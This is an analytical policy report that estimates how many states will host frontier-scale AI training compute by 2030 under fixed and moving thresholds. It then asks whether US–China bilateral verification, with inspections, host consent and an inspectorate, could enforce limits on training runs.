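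A state that can train a model may not be able to use it widely. With a few hundred chips, it could run some copies but not millions, so a danger that depends on large-scale use would spread more slowly than the training figures suggest. But a single copy may be enough to cause harm if the danger comes from information the model can provide.

A compute threshold keeps covering the same capability only if someone lowers it over time. To cover what a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can do today, a treaty's limit would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP after four years if the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, and to 8 × 10^22 if it falls 6-fold. Developers are also harder to track at that level. Epoch AI warns that the true number of models around 10^23 FLOP could easily be four times its projections. At the 3-fold rate, 200 H100e could complete the 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP run in 90 days, and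 far more countries have that many than will ever have a site like Colossus 2.

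## Forecasts of the number of host states to 2030

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of how many states will host frontier-scale training compute. There is apparently none on the forecasting site Metaculus, or from Good Judgment, the RAND Forecasting Initiative or the Forecasting Research Institute. Existing forecasts cover national shares of compute, the world total or the size of the largest site. They can support a rough count of host states only with further assumptions about which sites will open.

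### What forecasters have asked instead

The closest Metaculus question is what percentage of the world's AI computing performance will be in the United States on January 1, 2028. In October 2025 the median answer of 122 forecasters was 64.4%, with a range of 53.8 to 77.7%. That now looks low, since the customs estimate for the first half of 2026 was already about 78%.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the American share of global compute to rise from about 60% in 2025 to 80% by 2028, according to IANS's *US to hold 80pc of global compute* (2026). He credits President Trump's tax, energy and regulatory policies, so he has a political interest in a high number, but his figure is close to the recent customs data. The Institute for Progress, by contrast, calculated that growth in AI's power demand could equal 60 to 330% of the growth in all American electricity generation, and concluded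 that most new AI data centers would have to be built abroad if those trends continued.

Other forecasts measure models, labs or compute rather than host states. Epoch AI expects the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030, but American companies could train nearly all of them in the United States. On a Metaculus page opened by PeterWildeford (2023), users expected between five and six frontier AI labs at the end of 2025. They also expected the largest model from an authoritarian country and the largest from any other country to differ by 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2030. That is about an eighteenth of the estimated compute for Grok 4, so this forecast is probably out of date.

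Fourteen traders on Manifold's prediction market *Will the largest machine learning training run (in FLOP)* gave a 75% chance that the largest run as of the end of 2030 will have taken place in the United States. Even if it does, several other states could have sites nearly as large.

Good Judgment Open's *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier* (2025) covers the largest American site planned for completion by 2030, with answer options from less than 3,000 MW to 6,000 MW or more. It helps estimate a moving threshold, but it is about plans that developers may not finish.

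### The Europe 2031 forecast

The most useful published forecast is in Europe 2031, a scenario by Daan Juijn, Stan van Baarsen and six others, last updated in June 2026. It estimates the world's AI compute in gigawatts and divides it among four regions.

Juijn and colleagues base their forecast of the world total on the compute forecast that the AI Futures Project, a research group, published in April 2025 with its AI 2027 scenario. That forecast put global AI compute at 435 GW by 2030. They expect slower growth because of limits in chip manufacturing. Capacity used to grow 3.4-fold a year and now grows about 2.2-fold, and they expect the rate to fall to 1.25-fold by 2031. They forecast that capacity will grow from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 to roughly 370 GW by 2031.

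They then check whether the industry could make that many chips. The main limit they consider is the supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. They assume about 700 of these machines by 2031, which could in theory make 780 to 870 GW of AI chips from 2026 onward. Using half of that capacity for AI would yield 390 to 430 GW.

The forecast requires 370 GW. About 30 GW already existed at the start of 2026, so factories would have to add 340 GW, or 39 to 44% of what the machines could make. This ignores retired chips. The check shows that 370 GW is physically possible, but not that customers will pay for it or that anyone will supply the electricity.

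The regional shares have different kinds of evidence behind them:

| Region | Share in 2031 | Capacity | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 100% | 370 GW | AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast, with slower growth |
| China | 15% | 56 GW | AI Futures Project's unpublished work |
| Europe | Just above 5% | 21 GW | List of existing and announced sites |
| Other countries | 11% | 41 GW | Judgment, supported by a partial list of announced sites |
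| United States | Just under 70% | 253 GW | What remains |

For Europe, Juijn and colleagues built a database of known or announced AI data centers of at least 10 MW. It shows about 2 GW of capacity at the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW in 2031. France has 37% of the 2031 capacity, and Norway and Germany have 9% each. Juijn and colleagues estimate that Europe's share of world compute is roughly 5% today and will rise to 8% in 2028 before falling. The 5% estimate may be too high. If world capacity grows 2.2-fold during 2026, to 66 GW, Europe's 2 GW will be only 3% of the total.

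The listed gigawatt-scale projects in countries outside the United States, China and Europe add up to 23.6 GW, but an 11% share would be about 41 GW. The remaining 17 GW would have to come from smaller sites, such as those planned in Australia, Malaysia and Japan, or from projects not yet announced.

China's 15% is an assumption based on work that the AI Futures Project had not published. The starting point of 11.5% today comes from Epoch AI's data on who owns chips, but the European figures come from a list of sites. The forecast therefore mixes ownership with location. China's current share is about 5% when measured in H100 equivalents instead of gigawatts. If the ratio between the two measures stayed the same, 15% of the world's gigawatts would be 6 to 7% of its computing power.

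The United States' share is calculated from what is left after counting other countries, so any error elsewhere changes it. The largest error is probably in completion rates, because Juijn and colleagues assume that developers will build most of what they have announced in Europe. If only 20 to 45% of the listed capacity outside the United States and China were running, Europe would have 4 to 9 GW and the other listed countries 5 to 11 GW. If American sites took all the remaining chips, the United States would have about 80 to 83% of the world total, as Bessent predicts. This estimate is probably too high, because the lists leave out small and future projects, but it shows how much the forecast's American share depends on announcements in other countries.

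### If Europe reaches 15%

Juijn and colleagues also describe a future in which European governments adopt a far more ambitious policy and the region reaches 15% of world compute, or about 55 GW. Most of the additional sites would open in 2030 or 2031, even if Europe decided in 2026 to build them. The best locations would be the Nordic countries, France, Spain and Portugal, along with old industrial sites in Germany and Poland that still have large grid connections.

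The world total would stay the same, because chip factories are already running near capacity and would send more of their output to Europe. The American share would fall by about 9 percentage points and China's by about 1.5. Juijn and colleagues expect other countries to lose a little too, but the American and Chinese losses alone add up to slightly more than Europe's gain, so the figures are only approximate.

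This future could add many host states or very few. With 55 GW, Europe could have one huge campus in France, or a 1 GW campus in each of twenty countries and many smaller sites. European governments might prefer the second for political reasons, since each would want some capacity at home, while developers would prefer fewer, larger campuses for training.

### A comparison with electricity forecasts

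The International Energy Agency (IEA) forecasts the electricity use of all data centers, including those that store files or run websites. These data centers used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, about a quarter of it in China, according to Advisor Perspectives' *International Power Plays* (2025). In the IEA's base case, their use rises to 945 TWh in 2030 and 1,200 TWh in 2035, Brookings reports. The IEA expects the United States and China to account for almost 80% of the increase to 2030.

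That leaves a little over 20% of the growth for all other countries, compared with their 16% of AI compute in the Europe 2031 forecast. The two figures are compatible, since ordinary data centers are probably more widely spread than AI training sites because companies put them close to their users.

The forecasts disagree much more about the total. Data centers typically average 60 to 80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 370 GW of AI compute would use 1,900 to 2,600 TWh a year, at least twice what the IEA expects all data centers to use in 2030. RAND's forecast is closer to that of Juijn and colleagues, with 68 GW for AI data centers in 2027 and up to 327 GW in 2030, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). But RAND also extrapolates from growth in chip supply, so its agreement with the Europe 2031 forecast is weaker evidence than it may seem.

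If the IEA is right about the total, companies will cancel or delay many planned sites in every region. That would lower the number of host states under a fixed threshold, but it might not under a moving threshold, since the largest American sites would be smaller too.

### Why a small share can be enough

One percent of 370 GW is 3.7 GW, about three times the IT power of Colossus 2. If the 370 GW includes cooling and other overhead, that 1% would give computing equipment 2.5 to 3.1 GW, still at least twice as much as Colossus 2 has. Norway's projected capacity of 1.9 GW would be only 0.5% of the world total but would exceed that of today's largest site.

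The fixed threshold of 100,000 H100e is lower still. At Colossus 2's efficiency, it takes about 84 MW, or 0.02% of 370 GW. One percent of the world's capacity could power more than 40 such sites. If each were in a different country, they would add more than 40 hosts and reduce the combined share of all other countries by only one percentage point.

Conversely, developers could spread the 41 GW in the "other countries" group over hundreds of sites of 50 to 80 MW each, none of which would reach 100,000 H100e with chips like those at Colossus 2.

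### A count for 2026, 2028 and 2030

The count below is this report's own estimate, not a published forecast. It depends on the size of the largest site at each date, which states have sites that could pass each threshold, and the chance that those sites open.

The size of the largest site sets the moving thresholds:

| | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site | 1.475 million H100e | 5 million H100e | 6.5 GW |
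| 10% threshold | 147,500 H100e | 500,000 H100e | 650 MW |
| 50% threshold | 737,500 H100e | 2.5 million H100e | 3.25 GW |
| Fixed threshold | 100,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |

The 2026 figure is the present size of Colossus 2. The 2028 figure is the earlier estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin. In 2025, Epoch AI gave the same 5 million for the completed site but expected it to be fully open by September 2027. The expected date is now May 2028.

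The 2030 figure is the least certain. It assumes that the record for IT power grows 1.5-fold a year from Fairwater's 2.26 GW, the rate implied by the sites Epoch AI expects to set records through 2028. Pilz and colleagues extended an earlier trend and got 9 GW for the leading system in 2030, with two million chips and a hardware cost of $200 billion. RAND extrapolated to 8 GW at a single location, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. RAND also expected that one location might need up to 1 GW by 2028, and Colossus 2 passed that two years early. If the record kept growing 2.3-fold a year, as it has since 2024, the largest site would need about 37 GW by the end of 2030. That is hard to believe, because it would be a tenth of the world total in the Europe 2031 forecast.

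The moving thresholds for 2030 are in megawatts because nobody knows how fast that year's chips will be. Using megawatts assumes that a new site abroad gets chips as good as those at the largest American site, which overstates the computing power of sites in most countries and greatly overstates it for sites in China.

#### Which states could pass

Under the fixed threshold, the United Kingdom is already the third known host, along with the United States and Malaysia. Google opened a data center in Waltham Cross, north of London, in September 2025. It has 88 MW of IT power and about 124,000 H100e, according to Globaia's copy of the Epoch AI registry. That is 8% of Colossus 2's compute, so the United Kingdom does not meet the 10% threshold.

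The next table sorts the states into groups for 2028 and 2030. Every state in the first group already has a large enough site except China, where a nearly finished building would take Horinger past the fixed threshold.

| Threshold and date | Operating or nearly so | Under construction | Announced only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 2028 | United States, Malaysia, United Kingdom, China | UAE, Portugal, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea | France |
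| Fixed, 2030 | The same four | The same five | France, Canada, Brazil, Norway, Australia, Japan, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Romania |
| 10%, 2028 | United States, Malaysia | UAE | France |
| 10%, 2030 | United States | UAE | South Korea, India, Saudi Arabia, Canada, Brazil, France, Portugal, Australia |
| 50%, 2028 | United States | – | – |
| 50%, 2030 | United States | – | UAE |

Some of these placements are judgments. Portugal is in the "under construction" column because Epoch AI gives a date for the expansion of its operating site. South Korea moves to "announced only" for the 10% threshold in 2030 because, at the typical Korean pace, the Donghae site would open so late that it probably wouldn't reach 650 MW that year. Malaysia drops out because DayOne Nusajaya has only 473 MW and no known plan to grow beyond that.

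#### How likely the sites are to open

The completion rates are those estimated earlier for countries other than the United States and China. For a site under construction, the chance of opening is 60% in the low case, 72.5% in the middle case and 85% in the high case. For a site that a developer has only announced, it is 5%, 15% or 25%. The expected number of hosts is then:

hosts = states already above + (construction rate × states with a site under construction) + (announcement rate × states with only an announced site)

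For the fixed threshold in 2030, the middle case is 4 + 0.725 × 5 + 0.15 × 10 = 9.1.

This method makes no sense for the end of 2026, which is only weeks away. Two sites could still change the count by then: the new building at Horinger, and the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, for which Epoch AI projected about 250,000 H100e. The low case for 2026 assumes that neither opens by then, the middle case assumes that only the Horinger building opens, and the high case assumes that both open.

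The results, rounded to whole states, are:

| Threshold | Completion | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 100,000 H100e | Low | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| | Middle | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| | High | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| 10% of the largest site | Low | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| | Middle | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| | High | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 50% of the largest site | Low | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Middle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | High | 1 | 1 | 1 |

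In the middle case, the number of hosts more than doubles under the fixed threshold but rises only from two to three under the 10% threshold. The choice of threshold affects the count much more than the completion rate does. Even if developers abroad build as much as the high case assumes, only the United States is likely to have a site at least half as large as the largest.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly expect the gigawatt-scale projects in Australia and France, both American allies, to match at best what the leading companies built years earlier. A 1 GW site in 2030 would have about 15% of the power of the largest site in this count, enough to meet the lower moving threshold but far below the higher one.

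#### Where the count could be wrong

The fixed-threshold count for 2030 is probably too low, because the completion rates measure the share of gigawatts completed, while a country can pass the threshold with one finished building. Chips are also becoming more efficient. If computing per watt keeps improving 1.4-fold a year from Hyperion's expected 2,200 H100e per megawatt in January 2028, a site opening two years later will have about 4,300 H100e per megawatt and need only 23 MW to pass. If half of the ten countries with only announced sites opened a building that large, the middle estimate would rise from 9 to about 13. Countries that haven't announced a big project could also pass. Indonesia's site on Batam already has 84,000 H100e, so one small expansion would be enough.

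China is the most important uncertainty under the 10% threshold. The count leaves China out because it includes only known sites and plans, but China could more easily build a large enough site by 2030. At 4,300 H100e per megawatt, a 650 MW site would hold about 2.8 million H100e, or 16 to 23% of what Huawei could make that year if Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory expands quickly. If China had 56 GW of AI data centers in 2031, as Juijn and colleagues assume, it would be surprising if none of them reached 650 MW. With a site that large, China would be a third or fourth host in the middle case, and the total would be about four.

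The largest American site could also be smaller or bigger than assumed. If Fairwater Wisconsin is late and Hyperion's 3.7 million H100e is still the record at the end of 2028, the 10% threshold will be 370,000 and Portugal could pass with the 470,000 projected for Sines. If the record grows in line with chip sales and reaches 9.2 million, Malaysia will fall below the threshold. The middle estimate for 2028 would be close to four host states with the smaller site and two with the bigger one.

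The formula also does not reflect that sites can fail together. A new war in the Gulf could stop both the UAE and Saudi Arabia from becoming hosts, and stricter American export rules could delay India and Brazil at the same time. The number of hosts could therefore end up outside the low-to-high range even if the average completion rates are right. The rates are also somewhat too high for 2028, because they include sites finished as late as the end of 2030.

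### Kennedy's nuclear forecast

President John F. Kennedy's forecast of the spread of nuclear weapons was far too high. In March 1963, when four states had them, he warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do. Kennedy was describing what could happen if governments did not act, but they did act. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, suppliers restricted exports of nuclear technology, and the United States protected allies such as South Korea and pressed them to give up weapons programs. Many other states could have built a bomb but decided that it was not worth the cost or the danger. Kennedy's mistake is a good reason not to count every state that could afford a frontier-scale site as a future host. But data centers, unlike nuclear arsenals, earn revenue. Governments compete to attract them, foreign companies often pay for them, and no treaty limits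 their number. A state also remains a nuclear power for as long as it keeps its weapons, whereas a state with a large AI site can stop counting as a host within two years, even if it keeps all its chips, if the threshold rises with the frontier.

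## How many host states bilateral verification can bear

In the middle estimate for 2030, nine states have a site of at least 100,000 H100e, but only three have one at least a tenth as large as the world's largest. For an agreement that caps the size of training runs, the relevant count is nine. Smaller hosts fall below the one-tenth threshold only because American companies keep enlarging their sites. If a treaty stops the leaders from training larger models, a state with a modest site no longer falls behind and could break the limit itself.

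The United States and China would therefore have to account for about seven other host states. Whether they could manage without an international inspectorate depends more on who controls the sites and whether the hosts let inspectors in than on the number of hosts.

### The arithmetic of pairs

If every host state inspects every other, each of n states has n − 1 partners. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2. Two states make one pair, five make 10, and 20 make 190.

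This overstates the problem if the United States and China do all the checking. They need one arrangement with each other, and each needs one with every other host, for a total of 2n − 3 arrangements for n host states. An international inspectorate needs one arrangement with each state.

| Host states | All check each other | Two powers check everyone | One inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
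| 5 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 9 | 36 | 15 | 9 |
| 13 | 78 | 23 | 13 |
| 20 | 190 | 37 | 20 |

The inspection workload depends on the number of sites, not states, and most large sites are American. New START's 18 inspections a year would barely allow one visit to each of the 15 Texas sites in Epoch AI's registry. Covering Malaysia would add much less work, because the large sites with Chinese tenants are close together in Johor.

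On the other hand, the formula understates the problem if a third state refuses entry. A single unchecked site, if large enough, would allow a violation however well the other arrangements work. Suppose each of the seven other hosts independently has a 90% chance of consenting. The chance that all seven consent is 0.9^7, or about 48%. With eleven other hosts, it is 31%. In practice, the decisions would not be independent, since the two powers would press all the hosts at once and each host would watch the others.

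*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that inspectors could treat a state's refusal to admit them as a sign of a violation, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation. This works only for states that have signed an agreement, because a state that never joined has not promised to let inspectors in.

### When two powers are enough

Verification by the United States and China alone is enough if every site outside their territory is too small for a prohibited run, belongs to a company that one of them can bind, or is in a state that consents to inspection.

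Size is the simplest condition. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, describes a compute threshold above which a violation becomes possible, so inspectors must verify all compute above it. The number of sites they can ignore depends on the treaty's limit. The minimum for a run of 10^26 FLOP is lower than the 16,000 H100e that could finish it in 90 days, since 4,000 could finish it in a year.

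*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which 160 H100e could complete in 90 days. The draft therefore forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100e outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two and a half years to reach the limit. The rule would cover nearly every country with AI chips. Cloud companies rent out training chips in 24 countries, and checking just those would take 45 bilateral arrangements if only the two powers checked other states, or 276 if every state checked every other.

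If developers learn to spread frontier training runs over several sites, inspectors will have to consider all the chips that someone could connect, including those at small sites and in different countries.

Control over the company reassures only the power that has it. If the US government orders an American company to refuse prohibited training runs in Abu Dhabi, China has only the Americans' word that the company obeys. A foreign site that only Americans can enter would even be a convenient place for the United States to cheat. China would need evidence of its own, for instance from monitoring devices that both sides have examined. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes devices that would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the work the operator has declared, but engineers still have to develop and test them.

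Without such tools, inspectors need to enter the data center. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that many ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that "increased access", such as physical inspection of data centers, can often replace them. Relying on access makes the host state's consent more important. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments could regulate AI models in use, likewise notes that governments need other jurisdictions to cooperate if they want to bind companies across borders.

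The INF Treaty of 1987 is a precedent for two powers verifying an agreement in nine host states, including themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The United States had bases for these missiles in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany, and the Soviet Union had bases in Czechoslovakia and East Germany. All seven of these countries agreed to admit the other side's inspectors.

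It helped that the missiles belonged to one of the two powers and that the hosts were their allies. West Germany's own 72 Pershing missiles, which the treaty did not cover, were an obstacle in the negotiations until Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap them. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty wherever a third country's companies own the chips.

### A Gulf campus, a Malaysian site and a European one

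Suppose an American company owns a campus near Abu Dhabi with 200 MW of modern chips. The campus would have the equivalent of about 237,000 H100s, or 15 times what a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP takes. The US government could order the company to hand over its records and to refuse prohibited work. It would have less control over the real project there, Stargate UAE, because the builder is Emirati.

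China could not, and its inspectors would need permission from the UAE, which agreed to cut its AI ties with China to get American chips. US officials would therefore have to ask the UAE to open the site to China, which they had wanted to keep out. The UAE would probably agree if both powers asked, because it depends on American chips for its later phases. Without inspections, China would learn less from satellite images of the smaller campuses that the UAE is considering than from images of most sites, because those campuses would have underground facilities.

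President Trump may not want American companies to build such campuses. On November 20 he said that his government would not allow them to build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His remark seems to conflict with the export rule that took effect the day before, which exempts American-owned buyers. If it became policy, more American-owned chips would be in the United States, where a treaty with China could cover them directly. But Gulf governments would still want compute, and they might get it through their own companies, which neither power can bind as easily.

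In Malaysia, DayOne Nusajaya's projected 584,000 H100e are also far more than a prohibited run would need. China can give orders to the tenants, who are probably Chinese, while the United States controls the supply of new chips and, since November, large rentals to Chinese companies. Malaysia looks better than the Gulf case because both powers have some influence there.

So far, however, the United States is using its influence to shut the Chinese companies out. After the rule came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that remote access "has been curtailed", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures.

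Enforcing the rule could even make Nusajaya harder to verify. If the Chinese tenants have to leave, the chips will probably stay in Johor. A Malaysian or Indian company might then rent them, and China would lose its influence over the user. The number of host states would not change, but the two powers would depend more on Malaysia's consent.

Malaysia's planned disclosure rules for data centers would give inspectors some records to start from. The government would presumably want something in return for letting them in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the United States could relax export bans on whole countries if it could verify how buyers use the chips. Malaysia, which now falls under the license requirement, would benefit.

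A European site with European owners would be the hardest case. The largest known sites in Britain and Norway belong to American companies, but one of the EU's planned gigafactories could open with about 62,500 H100e. That is four times what a 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs. Neither power could give orders to the gigafactory's owners. The United States could refuse to supply the next generation of chips, but the installed ones would be enough for the run.

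Verification in Europe would therefore depend almost entirely on the host's consent. The EU could offer some information, since it already regulates the providers of large models under the AI Act. But European governments probably wouldn't admit American and Chinese inspectors without the right to send their own to the United States and China. If all seven other hosts insisted on this right, American sites would receive inspectors from eight countries instead of one, and American companies would have to guard their secrets from more governments.

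| Condition | US-owned campus in the Gulf | Malaysian site rented by Chinese firms | European site with European owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too small for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | No | No | No, at gigafactory size |
| One power can bind the company | Yes, the United States | Partly: China through the tenants, the United States through chip supply | No, apart from US influence over future chips |
| Host consents to inspection | Likely if both powers ask | Possible, at a price | Possible, probably only with reciprocal rights |

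The number of hosts that the United States and China can handle therefore depends on which countries they are. The two powers could probably reach agreements with several countries that depend on American chips and on trade with China. A single large host with its own companies and enough political weight to refuse could be harder to deal with than a dozen such countries.

### What proposals assume about membership

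*An International Agreement* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that warns of human extinction from AI. Its draft agreement would apply to everyone but put the United States and China in charge, as the first members of an executive council. The council could later admit other states with significant power or influence over AI development. MIRI chose these two because they are the leading powers and most frontier development takes place there. It wants a small council because an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to approve the changes.

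MIRI gives this reason for including the rest of the world: "For a halt to be effective, it must extend to all countries." It estimates that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted without global enforcement, it estimates that the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. The second estimate is close to the lag of one to two years calculated earlier for a state that has a tenth of the leader's compute and learns the leader's methods.

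Under the draft, the two powers would win over other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that stayed outside would face economic sanctions and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If one tried to build superintelligence, members could take further steps to disrupt the work. MIRI expects nearly all states to join once they understand the risks. This expectation is one of the weaker parts of the plan, because a host may accept that the risks are real and still hold out for better terms.

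The draft also separates making the rules from verifying compliance. A technical body would coordinate verification, but the United States and China could each gather evidence independently. MIRI thinks voluntary declarations would fail because each power would assume the other was hiding chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, focuses more on what inspectors must establish than on which states should join. One of the verification goals it sets is to confirm that "no actor has hidden AI data centers" that could be used for violations, which extends the search beyond two countries. Intelligence agencies could look for hidden sites without a host's permission, but the paper notes that other states would find it harder to check the agencies' findings.

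Harack and colleagues, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, think an institution is most needed when three or more states must cooperate. Because Malaysia and the United Kingdom each already host more than 100,000 H100e, an agreement between the United States and China would require three or more states to cooperate from the start.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats two-party and many-party agreements as separate designs. It describes bilateral agreements in which two states might limit their training runs and verify each other, and contrasts them with a treaty whose inspectors could enter any member state. It also cites Belfield's proposal for a non-proliferation treaty covering the most advanced AI chips. A US–China agreement with inspections in Malaysia and the UAE would fall between the two designs.

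### An inspectorate or an earlier start

An international inspectorate would make it easier for hosts to consent. Malaysia trades heavily with both powers, and its government could defend admitting international staff more easily than admitting officials from either rival. France might accept inspectors who also inspect the United States, but it would reject a special regime for smaller states. Other governments would also have more reason to believe the findings of a body they belonged to.

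*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) sketches an inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Hardware on or near the chips would confirm ordinary compliance without revealing a company's secrets. The inspectorate would look more closely if, for example, a site missed a scheduled report or its computing did not match its declared work. This would spare most sites frequent visits, but the hardware is not ready. RAND's researchers think states could probably get around such technical checks until much more research is done.

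The main argument for starting with two powers is speed. The IAEA opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which strengthened its role, came 11 years later, in 1968. On the same timeline, an AI inspectorate that opened today would get its main treaty in 2037. By then, many more states could have enough chips for a prohibited run, even if few of them kept pace with the leaders. MIRI also warns that delay lets AI hardware spread, making it harder to track.

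Two powers could begin by inspecting each other's sites and testing monitoring equipment there. Together they host about 82% of the world's AI compute by the customs estimate. But the remaining 18% is about 5.8 million H100e, enough for some 360 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP if it were all in suitable clusters. A bilateral agreement could therefore cover most of the world's compute and still leave enough outside it for many violations.

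The IAEA's history may also make an inspectorate look slower than it has to be. RAND's researchers cite the reactions to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks as evidence that a severe threat can bring deep cooperation fairly quickly. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* concedes that international agreements are hard to enforce in times of tension, even with an inspectorate.

Two-party verification has that weakness too. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. If the United States and China fell out, each could expel the other's inspectors. International inspectors might at least keep working in third countries.

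It is probably better to start with two powers but seek the consent of other hosts from the beginning, because a government has more reason to accept inspections before its chips arrive than after. The United States could make consent a condition of its export licenses, provided the condition also covered Chinese or international inspectors. This would not work for Chinese chips or for chips already installed. An inspectorate or reciprocal rights would still be necessary for the independent European host.

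### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The U.S. and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, but nothing they have published shows that they are discussing how to verify limits on training. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on September 24 that they had just held their first AI dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" the next day, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and China confirmed it on September 26 as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

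*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. In them, the two governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, hold another exchange in or by November, and create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The quoted passages do not mention verification, chips or data centers.

On November 10, Bessent said he also expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the two governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

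Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Back in Washington the next day, Trump said "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details, KJZZ reports. News outlets do not seem to have reported a separate session of the dialogue in November.

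Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The VOA article also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, so his government is unlikely to propose an international inspectorate.

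An incident channel is much less demanding than verification, since each government decides what to report about itself. But in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says both countries would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations currently allow.

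The channel could still help build trust. MIRI proposes to reach its full agreement in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency measures. But a channel between two governments may miss incidents in other host states. If a model running in a Johor data center caused damage, the data center's Malaysian operator might not have to report it to either the United States or China, although a Chinese tenant might have to tell Beijing.

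Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
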